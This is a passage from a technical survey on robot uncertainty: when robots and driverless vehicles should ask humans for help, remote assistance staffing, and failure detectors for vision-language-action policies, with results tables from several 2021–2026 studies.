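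This penalty applies only when both the right action and a wrong one are above the threshold. Training therefore teaches the model the right action first, then pushes wrong actions below the threshold.

In a simulated grid world with six possible actions and a target of 95% correct plans, the trained model needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. The share of missions it completed without any help rose from 41% to 50%. On tasks with unfamiliar objects and a different layout, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6%. But most of the improvement came from ordinary training, since the untrained model needed help at every step. The model had only about a billion parameters, so the gain may differ for larger models.

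A robot can also ask for the wrong kind of help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists work related to KnowNo, including a method that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult ones. A person can clarify an ambiguous instruction in a sentence, but words may not help if the instruction is difficult to carry out, as when the robot cannot fit a block into a hole.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a robot arm that distinguishes these cases. Its software samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each with a world model and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction determines which options to keep. If only one movement is left, the arm carries it out. If several options are left, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" is left,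 it asks a person to guide the arm by remote control and later learns from the correction.

When the arm moved a cup, people intervened for 6% of the time steps. The rate was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the requests. When the arm inserted a block, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one time step, however long the answer took, so the figures measure physical corrections better than they measure people's time. The figures also leave out time spent watching.

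KnowNo treats all mistakes alike, but a wrong answer about a toy matters less than one about a metal bowl. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) instead bases the decision on costs. In a simple version, let $p$ be the probability that the robot's best action is right, $c$ the cost of a question and $w$ the cost of a mistake. If the person is always right, the robot should ask when

$$p<1-\frac{c}{w}.$$

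If asking a question carries a penalty of 5 and ruining a microwave carries a penalty of 100, the robot should ask when it is less than 95% sure. If the mistake's penalty is only 10, it should ask when it is less than 50% sure. Unlike conformal prediction, this rule needs a calibrated probability. In one variant in the paper, the robot can also check force and gripper readings instead of asking a person, and this check has its own penalty.

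### Handing over control during learning

Many robots learn by imitating people's movements. A person first demonstrates the task, then takes over when the robot struggles, and the software retrains on the corrections. If the person has to decide when to take over, they must watch the robot constantly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot request the handover instead. In state $s$, with proposed action $a$, it does so if

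$$\text{Novelty}(s)>\delta\quad\text{or}\quad 1-\hat Q(s,a)>\beta .$$

Novelty is how much the actions proposed by an ensemble differ. $\hat Q$ estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal, giving less weight to success that takes longer. The risk term catches difficult but familiar moments, such as threading a ring over a peg, which the robot may have attempted many times.

The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask for help, for example at 1% of time steps. The software then sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited would exceed it. To avoid switching back and forth, the robot takes back control only when the estimated risk is well below the level that triggers a request and its proposed action is close to the person's.

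In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots that threaded rings over pegs. In the three methods where the robots asked for help, participants played a memory game between requests. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

| Who or what triggers a handover | Interventions | Human actions | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk (ThriftyDAgger) | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 |
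| Predicted difference from the person's action (SafeDAgger) | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 |
| The same, with longer interventions (LazyDAgger) | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 |
| The person (HG-DAgger) | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 |

ThriftyDAgger needed 0.9 interventions per successful insertion, compared with about 2 for LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger and 7.4 for SafeDAgger. Its advantage came partly from interrupting people less often rather than from reducing their total effort. In separate training with one simulated robot, it used 44 human actions per successful episode, while the other methods used 13 to 20, because each of its interventions lasted longer. The trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 for the best alternative, and in all 20 attempts with a person available. Removing either the novelty or the risk trigger lowered the number of unaided successes to 49.

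These thresholds don't account for changes in what the person wants. KnowNo has the same weakness, because its guarantee assumes that new users resemble those in the calibration data. Labeling 400 new examples took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones, which is too long to repeat every time a person's preferences change.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, instead recalibrate whenever the person provides an action. The software predicts a range for the person's next action and adjusts its width $q_t$ with a rule similar to that of Gibbs and Candès:

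$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha).$$

The symbols $\mathrm{err}_t$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have the same meaning as in that rule, and $p_t$ is the probability of receiving an action at that step. Rare answers therefore count for more. The range doesn't change without an answer. A wide range makes the robot more likely to ask for help.

In simulation, Zhao and colleagues changed the place where the person wanted a cup. With their method, the share of time steps with human input rose from about 20% to about 60%, while it stayed near 30% with a method based on ensemble disagreement. The ensemble's models had learned the old goal and mostly kept agreeing on it. After retraining, the robot that had asked more followed the person's new intention more closely. Asking fewer questions therefore isn't always better. But the experiment concerned learned movements, and the method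 may work differently with a language-model planner.

### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Companies that operate driverless vehicles rely on human answers on a much larger scale. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a vehicle's question or suggests a path, without driving the vehicle directly. In February and March 2026, seven companies described their operations in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, a critic of their practices. The companies had an interest in making their vehicles look independent, but several gave useful details.

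Requests usually come from situations that the software has trouble interpreting. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of an unusual road closure for Aurora's driverless trucks. Motional's cars may stop and ask when they find unfamiliar traffic controls at a pickup point. Waymo wrote in its letter that its vehicles also ask even when they could proceed confidently, and that some requests only check whether a car is occupied or clean. The letters describe situations but give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company uses a calibrated rule.

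Better driving software can reduce the need to ask a human about particular situations. According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, after the cars became better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages don't show how much the total number of remote interactions changed.

At Motional, the assistant sees views from the outside cameras and sensors and the car's proposed plan, and can approve the plan or suggest another path. Zoox's assistants can access what the vehicle's sensors pick up, including sound, and its planned actions. In both cases the vehicle's software keeps control and can reject the suggestion, for example because an object is in the way. As a last resort, however, Tesla's staff can take direct control of a vehicle that is stationary or almost stationary and drive it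 at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

Waymo says people answer its cars' requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving or waiting on its own in the meantime, and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. If no answer comes, Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars stay stopped if nobody can solve the problem remotely, and the company may send someone to the scene.

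The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) raises particular concern about transmission delays. Waymo's median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. At 10 meters per second, a car travels 2.5 meters in 250 milliseconds, but 50 meters while a person takes five seconds to understand the scene. The remote assistant's thinking time therefore matters more than the network delay, as long as the connection holds.

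### How many people a fleet needs

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

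Waymo's figures set an upper limit on the average time assistants spent on each trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet made about 400,000 trips a week, so the average was at most 106 seconds per trip. The real figure must be lower, because assistants also wait between requests.

The number of people a fleet keeps busy is the number of cars times the requests per car per hour times the hours each request takes. If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, that is

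$$1{,}000\times 1\times\frac{30}{3{,}600}\approx 8.3\ \text{people}.$$

Nine people could handle the average load, but requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If requests arrive at random and answer times are exponentially distributed, as queueing theory usually assumes, a car would wait 34 seconds on average for one of nine people to become free. With 12 people, the average wait would be about 1.4 seconds.

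False alarms can overwhelm such a team. If each alarm took 30 seconds to check, a single car producing 360 false alarms an hour, as in the earlier example, would keep three people busy. Software therefore has to combine or dismiss most alarms before they reach a person.

The calculation also assumes that cars need help independently of one another. A power cut that turns off traffic lights across a city, as in San Francisco in December 2025, can cause many cars to request help at once. If the rate rises to 20 requests per car per hour, the same fleet needs about 167 people. A team of 12 can answer only 24 requests a minute, so it would take 42 minutes to answer a single request from each of the 1,000 cars.

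A company could keep 167 people on duty, but nearly all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Moving staff between cities helps only if the cities don't have problems at the same time. Otherwise, the cars need a fallback that doesn't depend on a human's answer. Stopping in place is one option, but it may block the road when hundreds of cars do it.

### When the person is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always answer correctly. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of its tasks, so if people were wrong 5% of the time, the share of correct plans could fall by up to 3.4 percentage points, from 87% to just below the 85% target. The effect grows with the number of questions. If a task requires five answers and each is right 95% of the time, all five will be right only 77% of the time.

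Remote assistants work under conditions that make errors likely. They join partway through an unfamiliar scene, see only what the sensors transmit, and have a few seconds to respond. Waymo measures both their accuracy and their handling time, which gives them a reason to hurry. The scene can also change while they decide. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 7 meters in five seconds, so a path that was clear when the robot asked for help may be occupied when the answer arrives.

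The vehicle can catch some of these errors by checking the suggestion against its current sensor data. This works well for a pedestrian it has detected, but less well when the vehicle asked for help because it could not interpret the scene. It may then be unable to recognize a wrong answer, as when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant's mistake.

People also tend to check less carefully when most alarms are false, which researchers call alarm fatigue. If 99 of 100 proposed plans are safe, an assistant who approves every plan without looking will be right 99% of the time and miss every dangerous one. A company that measures only average accuracy would hardly notice the problem. In Hoque and colleagues' study, participants found SafeDAgger's frequent requests frustrating, but the sessions were too short to show whether people become careless over months of work.

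The cost rule can account for such errors. If the person is right with probability $r$, asking is worthwhile only when $p<r-c/w$. If a question costs 5 and a mistake costs 100, the threshold falls from 95% for a person who is always right to 85% for one who is right 90% of the time. In the second case, a robot that is 88% sure should act without asking, unless it can stop safely for less than the expected cost of a mistake.

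## Detecting failure in robots run by a single learned policy

A robot that weighs the burden of asking a question against the harm of making a mistake needs a probability that its next action is right. Many robot arms now run on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements, and they have no module that computes this probability.

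When a robot's software is split into modules, engineers can read a label's probability or a position's covariance where one module passes its output to the next. Inside a VLA model, each layer passes on thousands of numbers, none of which has a fixed meaning such as "distance to the cup". The model also has no separate planner that could widen a safety margin when uncertainty is high. Engineers can still record the images, the internal numbers and the proposed movements, label each run a success or a failure, and use this data to build a score that triggers an alarm.

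### What the policies can do in late 2026

In familiar scenes, the best policies rarely fail. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) tested three policies on LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, allowing twice the usual time. The largest, π0.5, has 3.6 billion parameters and completed 97% of all tasks and 95% of the long ones. SmolVLA, which is about an eighth the size, completed 83% and 61%.

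Success rates fall sharply when the scene changes. On LIBERO-Pro, which swaps the objects' starting positions or alters the task, π0.5 averages only 13%, according to results collected in *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Physical tasks are also harder. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained separate versions of π0.5 for three of them. The robot folded cloth in 60% of attempts, stacked plates in 75% and picked up cubes in 50%.

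These policies are also poor at correcting their own mistakes. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 recovered from 31% of its errors and SmolVLA from 3%. Training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they barely cover what to do after a mistake such as dropping an object. When Landeg and Tambe doubled the time limit on the long tasks, success rose by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

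### Why varied actions need not mean doubt

The spread of the proposed movements is the obvious score, but it doesn't reliably indicate failure. Suppose a robot's policy has learned from demonstrations to grasp a cup from either side. If half of 32 sampled movements end 10 centimeters to the left of the cup's center and half end 10 centimeters to the right, their standard deviation is 10 centimeters, although every one of them would work. If all 32 movements went to the same wrong cup, the standard deviation would be close to zero.

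Many policies vary their outputs by design, because they generate each movement from random noise. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), measuring the spread of the outputs detected only 26% of failures when two simulated robots had to close a box.

### Comparing successive plans

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, checks instead whether successive plans agree. The policy proposes $h$ actions at a time, but the robot carries out only the first $k$ before the policy proposes $h$ new ones. The two plans therefore overlap for $h-k$ steps. The software samples many plans at each decision and adds up the statistical distances $D$ between the overlapping parts:

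$$\eta_j=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\bigl(P_i^{\text{old}},\,P_{i+1}^{\text{new}}\bigr),$$

where $P_i^{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions in plan $i$, and $P_{i+1}^{\text{new}}$ is their distribution in the next plan.

The distance is close to zero if half the sampled grasps are on each side of the cup in both plans, and large if all the samples jump from left to right between plans. The score also rises when the samples settle on one side, but that happens in successful runs too, and the threshold allows for it. To limit false alarms, Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs.

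The score stays low when a robot steadily does the wrong thing, such as standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to hit something.

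In the box-closing task, the consistency score caught 99% of failures, with false alarms on 6% of successes. Scores based on how unfamiliar the camera images looked also caught nearly all failures, but they raised false alarms on every success when the boxes were of unfamiliar sizes. Under conditions that mostly produced steady failures, the consistency score caught only 44% of failures, while the two checks together caught 93%.

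Agia also tested a physical robot that pushed a chair into place. In ten failed runs, the consistency score caught eight failures, the vision-language model caught nine, and together they caught all ten. The first alarm came 9.6 seconds into the run on average. There was one false alarm in ten successful runs. These samples are small, so catching all ten failures is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The threshold also came from only ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

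*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also found that only a combination of signals was reliable across tasks. One of its two scores worked best when the robot made rapid, jerky movements, and the other when it kept repeating a failed attempt.

### Learning from successes alone

Sampling many plans at every step is slow. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which avoids repeated sampling and needs no examples of failure. Its most consistent score uses a network trained on camera features and robot positions from successful demonstrations. The network converts each observation into a list of numbers $Z$ that looks like standard Gaussian noise if the observation is familiar. The score is $\lVert Z\rVert^2$, the sum of the squared numbers. For a list of 100 numbers, the score should be around 100 on familiar observations and higher on unfamiliar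 ones.

A successful run may look more unusual while the gripper closes than while the arm moves through empty space, so the threshold varies over time. Let $\mu_t$ be the average score at time $t$ in successful runs and $m_t$ a measure of its usual variation. Each successful calibration run $i$, with scores $s_{i,t}$, then supplies one number:

$$r_i=\max_t\frac{s_{i,t}-\mu_t}{m_t}.$$

The alarm sounds when the current score exceeds $\mu_t+q\,m_t$, where $q$ comes from the rank argument of split conformal prediction. Each run counts once, so the chosen error rate limits false alarms over a whole successful run.

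FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on physical arms. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the best score for each task, and engineers wouldn't know in advance which score that was. The alarm usually came before a successful run would have ended, whereas alarms from Agia's consistency score usually came after that point. Computing Agia's score also took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for FAIL-Detect's.

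On the physical arms, the main problem was false alarms in new conditions. The robot had learned to fold a red towel and to wipe up a spill with a white or gray one. When the researchers crumpled the red towel and put a spatula beside it, or supplied a green towel for the spill, thresholds set from ordinary runs often marked nearly every run as a failure. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but engineers can set these only after the robot has succeeded there several times.

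### Reading the policy's internal features

A detector that has seen failures can learn to distinguish them from harmless novelty. The method in *SAFE* (2025) takes the numbers $e_\tau$ from the policy's last internal layer at each step $\tau$ and passes them through a small network $g$. One version adds up the results:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau\le t}\sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training requires only the outcome of each run, not the moment at which it went wrong. The threshold again varies over time and comes from successful runs.

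The method relies on failures on different tasks tending to produce similar values in these internal features. Across four combinations of policy and simulator, this version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training data and 0.78 on new ones. Scores based on the probabilities of the policy's outputs had average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.56 on the training tasks, close to guessing. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. Some alarms came early in failed runs, but in two examples with physical robots, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

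Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFECAST* that SAFE becomes less reliable when conditions differ from those used for calibration. They reran the policies with added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, then used these runs for both training and calibration. This raised the area under the detection curve from 0.55 to 0.67 for one policy on a physical arm and from 0.26 to 0.38 for another. These areas cover only the thresholds tested, so they aren't comparable with ordinary AUROCs.

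The results are less encouraging on a second measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught. For the weaker policy, SAFECAST raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but a rule that predicts failure every time scored 0.73 because most runs failed. For the other policy, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and the same rule scored 0.77. The extra data therefore improved the detector but didn't always make it useful. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

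### Predicting an action's risk before the robot takes it

The detectors described so far look for signs of failure in the current situation or plan. ReAP also predicts the outcome of proposed actions. One network compresses the current camera images into a latent state and estimates the risk of failure from it. A second network, which works like a world model, predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed actions. ReAP estimates the risk from this predicted state in the same way, and raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold. Both thresholds come from successful runs.

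During training, the target risk is zero throughout a successful run. In a failed run it rises steadily from zero at the start to one at the end, because the early images often look normal.

The prediction depends on the proposed actions. When Liu, Qing and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. In physical tests with 40 runs per task, the complete monitor's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth (69% for SAFE), 90% for stacking plates (89% for SAFE) and 80% for picking up cubes (68% for SAFE).

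The ReAP study also compares when the alarms came. The table shows results for the policy π0 on ten long LIBERO tasks. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the reported balanced accuracy and detection rates.

| Score | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Average alarm time relative to the start of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger (error in generating actions) | 99% | 93% | 12% of the run earlier |
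| Sentinel's consistency score alone | 94% | 78% | 8% earlier |
| FAIL-Detect's density score | 84% | 12% | 10% later |
| SAFE | 84% | 11% | 2% later |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 5% earlier |

An early alarm is of little use if it also sounds in most successful runs. Only ReAP gave early alarms with few false ones, though it missed more failures than the others. With another policy, OpenVLA, ReAP was again early on average but gave false alarms in about 27% of successful runs. The timing figures exclude missed failures and are approximate, because a language model estimated when each failure began. The comparison used 32 sampled plans for the consistency score, rather than the 256 used in the FAIL-Detect study, and left out Sentinel's vision-language check.

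### New tasks, policies and robots

Detectors are less accurate on tasks they weren't trained on. When Liu, Qing and colleagues trained ReAP on seven tasks and tested it on three others, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% when it had trained on all ten. The other methods scored between 59% and 66%. These figures benefited from thresholds calibrated on successful runs of the new tasks, which a robot would not have when first attempting a task.

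ReAP uses only camera images and proposed actions, so engineers can attach it to a new policy without changing its design, but it was less accurate on a policy it had not been trained on. When tested on π0, it had a balanced accuracy of 82% after training on OpenVLA, compared with 87% after training on π0 itself. When tested on OpenVLA, its accuracy fell from 77% to 68% if it had been trained on π0 instead. SAFE uses a policy's internal numbers, which differ between networks, so it generally needs new training for each policy.

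There is much less evidence about whether detectors work on new robots. The SAFE paper does not establish whether its detector would work on a different robot body. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector entirely in simulation and calibrated it on a physical arm, and it did better than one trained only on a small set of physical runs. Their result is evidence about transfer from simulation to reality, but not about transfer between types of robot.

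### From an alarm to a prevented failure

In ReAP's physical tests, the software recorded the alarms but the robot carried on. Such tests measure detection, and only a few studies measure how many failures an alarm prevents.

Landeg and Tambe tried a simple response to predicted failure, called Backtrack. A small network reads the policy's internal features and estimates the probability that the run will fail. When the estimate exceeds a high threshold, such as 0.97, the arm reverses its recent movements and the unchanged policy tries again. If the arm backs up past the point where it grasped an object, the gripper reopens. Objects the robot has knocked over stay where they are.

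On the long LIBERO tasks, Backtrack raised SmolVLA's success rate from 61.0% to 68.4%, π0-FAST's from 85.3% to 92.4% and π0.5's from 94.7% to 96.3%. This cut their failures by 19%, 48% and 30%. The time limit was the same with and without Backtrack, and it included the time spent backtracking. The gain for π0.5 is the least certain, since it was only 0.7 percentage points on the test runs that weren't used to choose the settings.

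Interruptions can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. Let $S$ and $F$ be the original shares of successes and failures, $c$ the fraction of failures that the response rescues and $b$ the fraction of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$cF-bS,$$

so the response helps only if $b/c<F/S$. For SmolVLA on the long tasks, $F/S$ is 0.64, which leaves plenty of room for error. On one suite of short tasks, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure, and spoiling 1% of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. As policies improve, a detector therefore needs fewer false alarms to remain worth using. A detector with ReAP's rates in the table would be right in about 80% of its alarms if the policy succeeded 80% of the time, but in only about 14% if it succeeded 99% of the time.

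Other responses try to repair the scene or change the instruction. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) gives the policy a corrective prompt after an alarm. Its learned detector caught 95% of failures, but only 61% of the failures it flagged were real. Additional checks before each intervention raised that share to 79%, and 75% of the recovery attempts succeeded.

Recova uses a vision-language model to compare recent images with the starting scene. If something has gone wrong, the model selects a learned recovery skill, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on a peg. It then checks the result before the main policy resumes, and a person takes over if no skill works. Across four tasks on physical robots, retraining the policy on successful runs and human demonstrations collected during operation raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. Recovery skills raised it further, to 87.5%.

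A robot arm at a table can usually stop safely while the software chooses a response. A walking humanoid cannot, so its monitor has to raise the alarm while the robot can still regain its balance. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, built such a monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. It switches from the walking policy to a separate balancing policy. The monitor estimates

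$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{0\le t\le 3\,\text{s}} g(x_t)\Bigr],$$

where $x$ is the robot's current state and $g$ is zero or less when the robot is upright and nearly still. A low $V$ means that the balancing policy would probably bring the robot to a stable stance within three seconds. The monitor switches when $V$ is too high or when the state is too unfamiliar for the estimate to be reliable, much as a latent safety filter treats unfamiliar predictions as failures.

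To reduce the number of unfamiliar states, Feng and colleagues trained a second program to push the simulated robot into new situations from which it might still recover. On a difficult set of pushes, this raised the share of recoverable states that the monitor recognized from 67% to 89%.

They then ran 4,096 simulated walks for each maximum push duration. In one set the walking policy worked normally, and in the other severe sensor noise and blackouts degraded it.

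| Longest push | Normal walker: falls without → with monitor | Runs interrupted | Degraded walker: falls without → with monitor | Runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% | 35.0% → 10.6% | 93% |
| 0.1 s | 0.6% → 0.4% | 3% | 37.7% → 11.7% | 94% |
| 0.2 s | 5.9% → 4.6% | 13% | 43.6% → 16.0% | 94% |
| 0.3 s | 12.2% → 8.9% | 20% | 47.8% → 20.8% | 95% |

For the normal walker, the monitor predicted every fall, but under the strongest pushes it prevented only 27% of them. It interrupted about six runs for each fall it prevented. The balancing policy probably could not have recovered from some pushes, however early the alarm came. With the gentlest pushes in the table, the counts were about 26 falls against 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

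The reduction was much larger for the degraded walker, but the monitor interrupted nearly every run, so part of the benefit may have come from spending less time walking. Under the strongest pushes, the normal walker's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a high-confidence prediction of a fall. Feng and colleagues suggest this could be long enough to start a movement that limits the damage. They also ran the monitor on a physical G1 without retraining it, but they report no fall rates for those trials, and the monitor's outputs are not calibrated.

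## Testing whether using uncertainty improves the whole system

A calibrated forecast or a sensitive alarm is useful only if it improves the robot's performance. The most direct test compares two versions of the software that differ only in whether downstream modules use the uncertainty estimate. These comparisons are less common than tests of single modules, and their results are mixed.

### From a limit on the system to a requirement on a module

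Deglurkar and colleagues start with a limit on the whole system. If $u$ is the robot's final action, $C(u)$ its cost and $c$ the highest acceptable cost, the designer requires

$$\Pr(C(u)>c)<\alpha .$$

They then sort the cases into groups $l$ according to how well a module's uncertainty matches its error. Leaving out a further split by type of scene, the requirement becomes

$$\sum_l \Pr(C(u)>c\mid l)\,\Pr(l)<\alpha .$$

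The first factor describes how the downstream modules handle each group, and engineers can estimate it by running those modules on recorded data. The second factor describes the upstream module, so its designers can use the inequality to determine how often each kind of mismatch may occur.

Suppose a detector gives each object a confidence score, which a tracker uses to estimate whether the object exists. Suppose also that the cost is too high in 5% of cases when the confidence is well calibrated and in 60% when it is poorly calibrated. If $\alpha$, the maximum share of all cases in which the cost may be too high, is 10%, then the confidence can be poorly calibrated in at most 9% of cases. A better tracker that reduces the 60% to 20% raises this limit to 33%.

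Deglurkar and colleagues compared trackers in an experimental system that uses images from a Boeing aircraft's cameras to warn pilots about vehicles on the runway before landing. The "Naive" tracker uses only the detector's latest confidence, while the "Regression" and "Histogram" trackers use the mean and variance of recent values. As the detector's calibration error grew, the trackers more often made large errors in estimating the probability that an object exists, and the increase was steepest for the Naive tracker.

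### Misses against false positives

Their second method measures robustness. Let $p_\varepsilon(x)$ be an input $x$ altered by an amount $\varepsilon$, and $f$ the whole chain of modules. The system tolerates the set of alterations

$$S=\{\varepsilon:\ \mathbb{E}_x[C(f(p_\varepsilon(x)))]<c\},$$

and a larger set means a more robust system. For the runway system, $\varepsilon$ is an amount of brightness added to every pixel. The comparison includes a baseline tracker that ignores confidence and starts a track when detections appear in enough frames. Both error rates in the table are relative to the number of real objects, and the last two columns give the share of tested brightness changes that each tracker tolerated.

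| Tracker | Miss rate | False positive rate | Tolerated, judged by misses | Tolerated, judged by false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 0.217 | 0.048 | 93% | 80% |
| Naive | 0.286 | 0.032 | 22% | 0% |
| Regression | 0.227 | 0.075 | 77% | 56% |
| Histogram | 0.204 | 0.079 | 82% | 17% |

The Histogram tracker has 0.013 fewer misses and 0.031 more false positives per object than the baseline, so it is better only if a miss is at least 2.4 times as harmful as a false positive. That is plausible for a landing aircraft, since missing a vehicle can cause a crash, while a false positive usually causes an unnecessary second approach. The Naive tracker is better than the baseline only if a false positive is over four times as harmful as a miss. The Regression tracker has more misses and more false positives than the baseline.

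Even the Histogram tracker's advantage is weak evidence for using confidence. Each rate is an average over 15 draws of landing scenarios, so a difference of 0.013 could be due to chance. The baseline might also miss fewer objects if it started tracks after fewer detections, though it would also produce more false positives. A fairer test would adjust every tracker to the same false positive rate and compare their misses.

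The baseline was also the most robust by both measures. The other trackers were more robust than the baseline only in how accurately they located objects. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that altered brightness makes the detector miss objects or report ones that aren't there, errors that even a tracker that uses uncertainty may be unable to correct.

The robustness figures count only alterations for which a fitted curve stays below the limit with 90% confidence, so a score of 0% may reflect an uncertain fit instead of a fragile tracker. For example, the Naive tracker scores 0% on robustness for false positives, although its false positive rate on unaltered images is 0.032, far below the limit of 0.11.

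### The same uncertainty with different responses

Deglurkar and colleagues also applied both methods to a driving system, using 12,452 recorded situations. A predictor forecasts the path of the nearest road user, and a planner and controller choose the car's path. One uncertainty measure is the spread around the most likely forecast path, and the other is how evenly the probability is divided among possible maneuvers.

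The experiments tested two ways of using these uncertainty estimates. When uncertainty rises, the "avoiding" planner gives more weight to possible collisions, while the "lane-keeping" planner gives less weight to the forecast and more to staying in its lane. The table shows costs relative to a planner given the other road user's actual future motion, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The percentages show the share of tested errors in the other road user's recent motion that each design tolerated.

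| Planner | Uncertainty measure | Overall driving cost | Tolerated | Safety cost | Tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | None | 1.44 | 9% | 0.46 | 4% |
| Avoiding | Path spread | −0.76 | 0% | 0.38 | 4% |
| Avoiding | Maneuvers | 2.90 | 8% | −2.63 | 7% |
| Lane-keeping | Path spread | −0.49 | 100% | 7.77 | 0% |
| Lane-keeping | Maneuvers | −0.19 | 100% | 8.28 | 0% |

Both planners used the same uncertainty estimates, but the avoiding planner became safer and the lane-keeping planner much less safe. The lane-keeping planner's overall driving improved, but it took less account of the other vehicle exactly when that vehicle's path was hard to predict. The results also depended on which measure of uncertainty was used. With the avoiding planner, uncertainty about maneuvers gave the best safety cost but the worst overall cost.

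The safety cost is the negative of the smallest distance to another road user. If the distances are in meters, the lane-keeping planner came about 8 centimeters closer on average than a planner that knew the future, and the safest design stayed 2.6 centimeters farther away. The differences could still be large in a few dangerous situations, even though the averages are small.

This analysis is open-loop, meaning that it scores each planned path from a recorded situation without the car ever driving it. Only a closed-loop test could reveal whether a cautious plan that looks good for a few seconds then leaves the car stuck at an intersection.

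### A closed-loop comparison

Shah and colleagues ran such a test in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic, with other vehicles reacting to the car. They connected three predictors to the same planner: HAICU, which accepts class probabilities; Trajectron++, which accepts only a single label; and one that assumes constant velocity. The planner applies a chance constraint to each possible future, so the predicted covariances determine how much room the car has.

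The table shows progress relative to a human driver, time to collision and nuPlan's overall score, with standard errors.

| Forecast length | Predictor | Progress | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Trajectron++ | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.89 ± 0.63 s | 0.64 ± 0.04 |
| 3 s | HAICU | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.44 ± 0.57 s | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| 3 s | Constant velocity | 0.78 ± 0.08 | 0.71 ± 0.36 s | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
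| 8 s | Trajectron++ | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 1.19 ± 0.40 s | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| 8 s | HAICU | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 2.52 ± 0.65 s | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| 8 s | Constant velocity | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 1.69 ± 0.75 s | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

With eight-second forecasts, HAICU's score is 0.24 higher than Trajectron++'s, a difference of more than three standard errors. Its lead over constant velocity is only slightly more than one standard error, and the differences in score at three seconds are similarly uncertain.

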